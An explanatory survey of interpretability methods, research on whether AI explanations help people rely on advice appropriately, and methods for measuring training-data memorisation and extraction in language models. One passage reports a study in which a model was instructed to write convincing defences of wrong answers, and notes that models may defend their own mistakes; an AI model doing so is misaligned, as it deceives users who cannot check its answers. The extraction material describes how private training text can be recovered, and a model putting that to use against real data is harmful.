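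Explaining a particular answer requires picking out the few neurons that matter for it, as attribution graphs already do with features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, and built a tracing method that works on neurons directly. This avoids the errors that replacement layers introduce. Autoencoders may still be useful for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models do pack concepts together there.

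The case against random mixing in neurons now looks strong for the open models that researchers have tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters points out that it is unknown whether this holds for the leading companies' unpublished designs. Neurons already have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These tools can answer a narrow question about a model, such as whether it is using a certain concept, much more often than they can explain a whole answer.

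### Influence functions

A full account of the computation would still not show where the model learned that Austin is the capital of Texas. Influence functions address this by estimating how an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more or less. The usual formula for the influence of document z on answer q is

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and ∇L(z) is the list of slopes of the loss on the document with respect to each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how those slopes change across the whole training set as the weights change. Its inverse reduces the estimated effect of z where the other documents strongly constrain the weights. The last multiplication, by ∇L(q), estimates how much the remaining change in the weights affects the answer. A positive result means that the document made the answer more likely.

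Suppose a model has one weight, and training sets it to 5, the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Without the 8, the weight would be 4. The influence method calculates how the weight changes when the 8 counts slightly less, then extends that change in a straight line to complete removal, which gives an estimate of 4.25. With thousands of numbers, the gap between the estimate and the true value would be negligible.

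The calculation is much harder for a language model because H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with seven billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) makes the problem manageable with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes its part of H with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with about two million. The method also adds a small constant, called damping, to keep the inverse from becoming too large.

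The program still has to calculate slopes for every document it scores, but it can calculate the part that depends on the answer once and reuse it for all of them, as *Usable XAI* (2024) explains. In that work's test, the program ranked 100 candidate documents for each answer, only one of which was the right source. A training set with billions of documents is too large to score this way, so in practice someone has to choose a shortlist, and the method can't find a document that isn't on it.

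The most direct way to prove that a document influenced an answer would be to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. This would take far too much computation for a large model, and random variation between training runs could easily hide the effect of a single document. Grosse and colleagues instead compared their estimates with the result of a small additional adjustment to the finished model. Agreement between the two supports the mathematical shortcuts used in the estimates, but it doesn't prove what full retraining would do.

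*TRAK* (2023) describes a check that needs fewer resources. Researchers train an existing model further on a set of short texts and pick out the facts it gets right only afterwards. The source of those facts must be in that set, so they can see whether a tracing method finds it. The check works well for small additions but less well for knowledge that a model has picked up from thousands of pages.

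Influence functions are also limited in other ways. Grosse and colleagues studied models before they were trained to be assistants, so their results concern how a response became available to the model rather than why the finished chatbot preferred it. Their models were also smaller than the one behind the chatbot whose answers they examined. Because influence patterns changed significantly with size, the researchers weren't sure how far their conclusions applied to the larger model.

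### OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* searches a model's training data for words that match its answer, rather than measuring the data's influence on the answer, and this makes it fast enough for everyday use. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens in an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

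OLMoTrace is fast because it searches an index of the training text that was sorted in advance. The index lists every position in the text, in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the section of the list left to search, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. From each point in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest phrase that also appears in the training text, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

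Most of these matches are common phrases, so the program keeps those least likely to occur by chance. It multiplies the overall frequencies of each phrase's tokens and keeps the phrases with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Three words that each make up 1 in 50 tokens score 8 in a million, while two words that each make up 1 in 100,000 score 1 in 10 billion, so the shorter phrase ranks higher. The program then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. An AI judge gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

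In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the source web page to judge its reliability. In another, a line in a Tolkien-style story matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The tool can show that a phrase isn't new, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A model may have learned a fact from a hundred pages that worded it differently from the page OLMoTrace finds.

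Small changes in wording also defeat an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it trailed another method by 30 to 45 points on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

The matches may also be in the least important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched an OLMo model's training text for matches with its answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in its decision. Proving that a matching document affected the answer would require the same test as for influence functions, which is retraining the model without it and checking whether the answer changes.

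Any developer with access to a model's full training data could offer a similar tool. But the leading companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check the sources of answers from the chatbots that most people use, as they can in seconds with OLMo.

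## Do explanations help people know when to rely on AI?

An explanation can accurately describe what a model did and still not help the person reading it. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving some participants an AI's advice, giving others the same advice with an explanation, and comparing their decisions. On average, explanations have improved decisions only slightly, though the effect has varied with the circumstances.

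### What explanations add to an AI's advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). A gain of two percentage points may be large in one task and trivial in another, so Haag converted each result to a common scale:

standardised difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

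The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. Suppose people who get an AI's advice without explanations get 70% of their decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A standardised difference of 0.5 would mean that explanations raise the average to 75%, and a difference of 0.1 would mean an increase to 71%.

People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had AI advice without explanations, which is less than one percentage point in the example. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

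Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear methods of assigning people to groups or dropping participants afterwards. The benefit of explanations over advice alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.05 in studies with a low risk. The 0.05 was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from slight harm (−0.04) to a small benefit (0.14). No type of explanation did significantly better than the others, whether it scored the inputs, showed similar cases or gave counterfactuals.

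These averages combine quite different results. Haag could not test some likely reasons for the differences, such as the AI's accuracy, because most studies did not report enough about them. In some studies, the people without explanations also saw a confidence score, which may have helped them in a similar way as an explanation would.

### Measuring trust and measuring reliance

Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI instead of observing what they do with its advice. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract, but the paper's own scale classes anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. At that level, explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196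 squared).

Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires. Suppose two AI systems give equally convincing explanations, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Explanations might raise users' trust ratings equally for both, and both increases would count as successes in a correlation between explanations and trust. The correlation can't show whether the trust is deserved, because it leaves out how often the AI was right.

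Measuring appropriate reliance takes more work. In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their minds. Researchers can calculate two rates from these records:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

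relative self-reliance = right answers kept against the AI's wrong advice / cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a doctor starts with the wrong diagnosis in 20 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's diagnosis in 15 of them (75%). The doctor also starts with the right diagnosis in 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps it in 6 (60%). An explanation that merely makes the AI more persuasive would raise the first rate and lower the second. An explanation that helps the doctor tell good advice from bad should raise at least one rate without lowering the other.

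Fewer than half of the 22 experiments reported relative self-reliance, while 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. According to the review, explanations based on features or similar examples had no effect on appropriate reliance. Only two experiments recruited people with relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not apply to professionals using real systems.

### Accepting more advice, right or wrong

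*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, suggests why explanations add so little. Bansal and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone did better than people, so they chose an AI about as accurate as their participants. The participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI's help improved their decisions, but explanations did not improve them further. Participants who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

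This sort of persuasion can look like better judgement if researchers measure only accuracy. For a choice between two options,

share of correct decisions = share of right advice × how often people accept it + share of wrong advice × how often people reject it

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and people accept 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. They make 74% of decisions correctly (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). With explanations, they accept 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy rises to 78%, although they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. If the AI were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower their accuracy from 65% to 60%.

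An experiment with interval counterfactuals, which describe a range of changes that would alter a prediction, leaves the same question open. Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some saw no explanation, and others saw SHAP scores, single counterfactuals or intervals. Only the people who saw intervals estimated prices significantly better than those who saw no explanation. However, their estimates were not significantly better than those of people who saw the other explanations, and they were no better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house.

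Participants later chose, for 30 more houses, whether to let the AI make the estimate or make it themselves. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanations, unless the researchers hid three of the house's ten features. Choosing the AI was probably sensible, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But they chose without seeing the AI's estimate or an explanation for that house, so the result reflects their general impression of the AI. Because the AI's accuracy stayed the same throughout, the experiment doesn't show whether intervals would have led people to rely just as much on a worse model.

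### Making people think first

Some researchers concluded that people were not reading explanations closely enough. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, or designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Participants looked at meals and chose ingredients to replace to cut carbohydrates. Depending on their group, they had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask to see it.

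These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation, especially among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that picks designs by user satisfaction might drop the most effective ones.

Even for professionals, thinking through a task before seeing an AI's suggestions is not always enough to know when to rely on them. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional analysts of sleep recordings to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. The analysts marked two recordings by themselves, then reviewed their work with an AI's suggestions. For one recording, the AI also showed its confidence and the signals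 that had influenced it.

The researchers combined several experts' marks into a consensus and compared everyone's work with it. With the AI's help, the professionals found 84% of the arousals instead of 69%, but the share of their marks that were correct fell from 51% to 44%. The overall score stayed at 0.57 out of 1 because these changes cancelled out. The professionals mostly added events that the AI suggested and rarely deleted any of their own. One person's missed events fell from 20 to 1, while false alarms rose from 156 to 236. The consensus included the professionals' own unaided marks, which may have favoured unaided work in the comparison.

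The paper also reports that explanations made AI-assisted reviews about 30% better than reviews with black-box suggestions. That figure compares the reviews with the clinic's own labels, which follow the standard the AI learned in training, so people could score well by copying the AI. The explanations also came with one patient's recording and the black-box suggestions with another's. The AI found 95% of the events the clinic had labeled in the first recording and 85% in the second. The explanations may have helped, but this experiment can't separate their effect from the difference between the recordings. Seven of the eight professionals were willing to use the system with few or no changes.

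### Making advice cheaper to check

People may skip an explanation because reading it takes as much effort as doing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), using mazes and a simulated AI that suggested which exit was correct. In a large maze, following a highlighted path to see whether it hits a wall is quicker than finding the way out. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People had less reason to check when the explanation was hard to follow. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

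This fits the mixed results elsewhere. A list of SHAP values for a patient may show what influenced a model, but a doctor often can't use it to check whether the diagnosis is right. A highlighted path through a maze contains nearly everything needed to check the answer, and it would be useful even if the AI had found the exit some other way.

Fact-checking is a more realistic test, because people can compare an AI's verdict with its sources. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims with an AI's verdict on each. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had spent building it. The AI judged this false, with a certainty of 31%. One group saw only the verdict and certainty, another also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.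 Everyone could click to read the two documents behind the verdict. One of the windmill documents showed that the claim left out the half of a quotation saying that a windmill at a good site could repay the energy in three years or less.

Participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to either figure. They said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more often than any other source of information. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 10 to 28% in earlier studies, where people had to follow links to other websites.

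Explanations did reduce how much people checked. 83% of participants without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% of those with one. Checking less saves time if the explanation summarises the documents correctly, but fewer people would notice if it didn't. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes people would have made without them.

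Warren and colleagues also report that people who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more, but the correlation they give is positive for all participants together and negative in each of the three groups. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in their use of the verdicts, so these figures are very unlikely to all be correct.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A language model's explanations are riskier than a bar chart of scores because they are fluently written. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate their trust in an AI's answers to 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a language model explain every answer and told it to defend the wrong ones.

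In about 65% of cases, participants said they based their rating on the explanation. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not significant. When they relied on their own knowledge instead, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Participants also trusted wrong answers less when the questions were easy. The explanations therefore posed the most risk to people who didn't already know the answer, and those people have the most use for an AI's help.

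Participants only rated their trust and didn't have to act on the answers, so the study doesn't show how often such explanations would lead to bad decisions. Its results are still worrying, because an attacker who can change only the text around a wrong answer may be able to keep users trusting it. The same thing can happen without an attacker when a model defends its own mistake.

People may look for the wrong signs when deciding which AI explanations to believe. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations. One of the best signs that an AI was right was an explanation that a language model judged to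 show a good understanding of the question, but the players' choices were more closely related to surface features such as quotations. Teams that cited confidence scores as the reason for their choice were right only 52% of the time.

Several participants in the fact-checking experiment made a similar mistake. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and these participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

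### When explanations have helped

Despite this, the quiz teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their own first answers and 59% for a randomly chosen AI partner. When they could have made each mistake, they gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time and failed to adopt an AI's right answer 3.9% of the time. The AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models are better, so a team today would probably have fewer mistakes to catch and more reason to defer to the AI.

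Explanations seem to have helped when they gave the players something to check. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one round, one AI agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, while another disagreed with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second AI's explanation because it cited the question, and its answer was correct. However, the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so AIs that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Players mentioned explanations as a reason for only about 4% of their changed answers, far less often than they mentioned agreement between the AIs.

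That agreement can also mislead people. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A second AI's opinion is weaker evidence than it seems if both AIs tend to make the same mistakes. An explanation can help only if people are still willing to consider that they might be wrong.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on how much the reader knows. Kraft and colleagues cite a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts gained nothing significant. Explanations probably help people who know enough to check the steps but not enough to reach the answer easily by themselves, which would explain why people with little knowledge are still easily misled. A junior doctor can recognise a fracture in the part of an X-ray that an AI has highlighted, but a patient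 may not be able to.

An explanation must also suit the decision, which Haag suggests is why no type came out ahead on average. For example, a counterfactual may help someone explore how a model behaves but distract someone who has to classify a case quickly. In one medical image task that Haag describes, explanations of why the AI had reached its answer took less mental effort and led to better performance than explanations of what would have changed it. In an investment task, explanations of the same general kind changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse. A hospital or bank therefore has to test an explanation on its own staff and task, including cases where the AI is wrong.

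Practice helps if people find out how they did. When a team's two AI partners disagreed and one was correct, teams picked the correct one only 27% of the time at the start of the quiz tournament, but 75% of the time by the end. They learned how reliable each partner was by seeing within minutes whether its answers scored. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a person who asks a chatbot for advice may never find out whether it was good.

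## How do language models memorise training data, and how is it measured?

A language model can lower its loss on a training passage by learning patterns that the passage shares with other text, such as grammar or common facts, or by storing the passage itself. Training rewards both in the same way. For most text, patterns account for most of the reduction in loss, but they can't predict a particular person's phone number, so the model can only get those digits right by storing them.

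### Memorisation without overfitting

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Secret Sharer* that memorisation starts before overfitting, the point at which further training on the same data makes a model worse at predicting new text. They trained a network on 5 megabytes of financial news plus one added sentence containing a social security number. The network had only about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole dataset, and they stopped training when it was best at predicting new text. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, it still supplied the rest of the number.

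In a related experiment, the network's memorisation of a planted number was strongest when the network performed best on new text, then weakened as it began to overfit. Today's chatbots use a different design, the transformer, but later researchers have found memorisation in transformers too.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason why an accurate model may have to memorise rare examples. The argument concerns models that label things, such as photos of birds, and defines memorisation by comparing two rounds of training:

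memorisation of an example = P(correct label after training with it) − P(correct label after training without it)

If a model labels a photo of an unusual owl correctly 95% of the time when the photo was in its training data and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the memorisation value is the difference, 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when this value is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

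Bird photos come in a few common kinds and many rare ones, a pattern called a long tail. In a dataset of n photos, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that the model will probably never be given another, so memorising them is useless. Others make up about 1 in n of all photos, and there are enough such kinds that getting them wrong would noticeably lower accuracy. A single example isn't enough to tell these two cases apart, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise every photo that is the only one of its kind.

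Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible method has an error rate of about 15%, and a method that doesn't fit these one-of-a-kind examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

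The proof covers labels, not passages of text. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and language support the theory, but that it is unclear how closely some of the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. Still, the argument makes it less surprising that models store secrets, such as phone numbers, that don't help them predict anything else. A training method that learns well from single examples has no way to separate the useful ones from the rest in advance.

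### Size, repetition and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured what affects how much training text a model can reproduce. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, because its training data, The Pile, was public. They prompted each model with the start of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Their sample deliberately included many passages repeated in The Pile, so the percentages are useful for comparisons but far too high as estimates for the whole dataset.

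Three things mattered:

- **Model size:** a model ten times as large recited 19 percentage points more of the passages, or almost 6 points for each doubling.
- **Repetition:** models rarely recited passages that occurred only a few times, but a model with 2.7 billion weights recited 53.6% of those that occurred 100 times.
- **Prompt length:** the largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

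Larger models are better at predicting text they have never seen, which might have explained the first result. To test this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on other web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Every model completed a much smaller share of randomly chosen passages, and the researchers estimated that the largest GPT-Neo model could recite at least 1% of The Pile.

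Unlike the other two factors, prompt length affects only how much of the memorised data a model outputs, not how much is stored in its weights. A test with short prompts will therefore miss some of it.

Newer work supports all three findings, with exceptions. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that memorisation rises with model size in much the same way in several newer model families. But the rate differs greatly between families, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily memorise a larger share of its data. Carlini and colleagues had already found that an OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's developers had trained it on much of the same text, but had removed duplicates and changed some of the sources. Carlini's team couldn't tell which change had made the difference.

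How often a passage is repeated in the training data can also be a misleading guide to whether it is memorised. In T5, a family of models trained to fill in missing words, passages that occurred about 140 times were memorised more often than passages that occurred somewhat more frequently. Many of the passages that occurred about 140 times were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict.

Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested three models with seven or eight billion weights on 50,000 web passages. Lengthening the prompt from 32 to 64 and then 128 tokens made the true continuation more probable in all three. They also put an unrelated or related document in front of the prompt, as a search-based chatbot might. This mostly affected borderline passages, suppressing more of them than it brought out. The models still reproduced passages they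 had memorised strongly.

### Canaries and exposure

A developer who wants to know whether a model will memorise secrets can plant some fake ones. *The Secret Sharer* calls these canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. The developer chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills in random digits, and adds the sentence to the training data. After training, the developer calculates how probable the model finds the planted sentence and each of the sentences that might have been planted instead, and ranks them. Exposure is

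exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

Nine digits allow a billion possible canaries. If the planted one ranks first, its exposure is about 30, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 20. If it ranks in the middle, as a typical unplanted number would, its exposure is 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses needed by someone guessing in the model's order.

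In one test, the researchers planted the number 281265017 in the training data. The model gave it the highest probability of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit.

A secret with high exposure may still not appear in normal use. In the same test, the model's most probable first digit was 0, so a user who let it continue the sentence would have got a different number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants codes in fine-tuning data (data used to train an existing model further), therefore measures separately how often the model produces them.

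Google used canaries to check Smart Compose, a feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Its model had trained on the emails of millions of users. Canaries that made up about one in a billion training sequences left no measurable trace. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which put it among the most probable thousandth of the candidates but far from first. A developer can use results like these to limit how often rare text appears in training. Outsiders can't use the method, because someone has to plant the canaries before training.

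### The 50-token test

To measure memorisation of text that occurs naturally in the training data, researchers usually run the extraction test with a 50-token prompt and check whether the model's next 50 tokens exactly match the original text. In The Pile, 50 tokens average about 25 words, which is longer than a typical sentence, so a model is unlikely to match them by luck. Developers have reported results from this kind of test for models such as Gemini and Llama.

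The test gives a yes or a no, and a single token can change the result. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that Pythia 12B, an open model, reproduced correctly for 36 tokens. The model ranked the correct 37th token second. Because the test always takes the most likely token, the output diverged from the passage and the model failed. With the random choice of tokens that chatbots usually make, the model would have produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, or about once in six tries.

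Other versions of the test allow different prompts or inexact matches, so the tester has to choose how long the prompt should be and how closely the output must match. *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* warns that these choices are often arbitrary and significantly change the reported rate.

### Counting the tries

Hayes and colleagues propose asking how many tries it would take to get a passage out. The probability p of producing it in one try is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the number of tries needed to succeed at least once with probability q is

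n = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

Suppose a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9. Then p, the probability of generating the whole passage in one try, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and a 95% chance of at least one exact copy takes about 580 tries. The 50-token test would produce this passage on the first try, because each correct token is the most probable one, so the result would not show that an ordinary user might have to ask hundreds of times.

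Now suppose that one of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong token in its position has 0.5. The 50-token test fails, yet about 1,300 tries would give a 95% chance of a perfect copy. A program can easily make that many tries, though typing them by hand would be slow. A thief looking for a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so only one try has to succeed.

Researchers can calculate n without running all those tries, by feeding the passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each token.

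On 10,000 emails from the Enron company, which are part of The Pile, the 50-token test extracted 1.3% from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. With unlimited tries, the figure rose to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, it rose from 3.07% to 16.07%, so the usual test missed more in the larger model. The test can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B appeared to leak more than GPT-Neo 1.3B on the 50-token test, but GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of tries.

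Given enough tries, a model might produce an email by chance. Hayes and colleagues tested this with emails from another collection that the model had not trained on. When they required a 90% chance of success within 500,000 tries, the model could produce 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of the Enron emails.

Exact matching still misses copies with a changed comma or a different word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that estimating how often a model produces such copies by repeated sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. Their search method calculates a minimum for that rate, using about as much computation as 20 samples.

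Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, count the tokens in a continuation that are not the model's top prediction. Larger Pythia models had fewer such tokens on average, and an attack that compared the model with a second one could sometimes recover continuations that had one or two. But these continuations were only ten tokens long, so a model may get nine right simply because the phrase is ordinary.

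### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a language model can store in total. They trained small GPT-style models, mostly with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting it by memorising it.

They measured this in bits. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely options, which takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704 bits. If a trained model gives the correct sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁴, anyone with access to the model needs only another 104 bits to specify it. The model has memorised the other 600. In general,

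memorised bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with it

As the number of sequences grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models did not use most of the extra bits to memorise data.

One method for real text compares the model with a reference model trained on much more data, so that good general prediction doesn't count as memorisation. Suppose the reference model needs 4 bits to encode each token, or 200 bits for a 50-token passage. If the model being tested gives each token in the passage a probability of 0.9, it needs only about 8 bits, so it has memorised about 192 bits of the passage.

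These figures show why a large model can't store all its training data. One version of Llama 3 has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, enough for about 140 million passages of 50 tokens at 4 bits per token. Its training data contained about 300 billion such passages, so it could store at most one in 2,000, and only if it stored nothing else. This ratio is a poor guide to whether a particular passage is stored, because a model may use its capacity for text that appears hundreds of times in its training data.

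Estimates of how much a model can memorise vary, and some are below 3.6 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on stored facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 in models that had to memorise random labels.

### Memorised or merely predictable?

Morris and colleagues also doubt that extraction proves memorisation. A model asked to add two numbers can give the right answer without having seen that sum before, and the right prompt can get a model to output almost any text. When the researchers trained models on web text without duplicates, the share of training passages they could extract fell as the dataset grew, until it almost exactly matched the share of unseen passages that the models completed correctly. They concluded that all the successful extraction from those models came from general skill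 at prediction.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, agree that reciting a training passage is not enough to show that a model has memorised it. In their extreme example, a model is given a passage and has to repeat it. OLMo 2 32B did this for 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of newer ones, so success shows only that the model can copy.

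One published test looks for a short prompt that makes a model produce a famous quotation, and it has a similar flaw. It found such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. But with an older Llama model, it also found one for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

To measure memorisation, a tester can run the same test on training passages and on passages that are as similar as possible but can't have been in the training data. The score on the unseen passages shows how well the model does by prediction alone, and only a higher score on the training passages counts as evidence of memorisation.

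They tried this on Wikipedia, again with OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from articles in the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ended. Given 50 tokens of an article, the model produced the next ten exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The estimated rate for unseen passages was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 divided by 7.54) were false positives, though the comparison can't show which ones.

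With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the unseen ones. The one unseen passage it reproduced was a copy of older text. Matching 50 tokens, the usual length, is therefore a good test of memorisation, but studies that rely on shorter matches may have overstated how much models memorise.

The team also used token probabilities to set a threshold for memorisation. They ranked the 5,000 unseen passages by probability and counted a training passage as memorised only if it scored above the fifth highest, which allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The threshold was 0.95 for ten tokens, because models often predict short phrases with near certainty, and about nine in a million for 50 tokens. After subtracting the false positives, measured memorisation was 2.64% at 50 tokens and 1.06% at ten, even though the model reproduced far fewer of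 the longer continuations.

### What Llama stored of *The Da Vinci Code*

There is no large set of similar passages to sample for a single book, so Cooper and colleagues compared it with a newer book by the same author. They paired Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with a novel Brown published after training ended. They slid a window along each book, using 50 tokens as the prompt and calculating the probability of the next 50. The highest probability in the newer book became the threshold for the older one.

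First they had to remove old quotations from the newer books. For example, the *Hunger Games* novel they used for comparison includes lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which a model could well have memorised.

The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was about 10⁻²¹. A 50-token continuation reaches this if the model gives its tokens a typical probability of 0.38, which is high for 50 consecutive tokens of a novel. By this standard, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 68.5% of the book, compared with 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. There was practically no evidence that it had memorised Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, so a model doesn't necessarily memorise a book in its training data.

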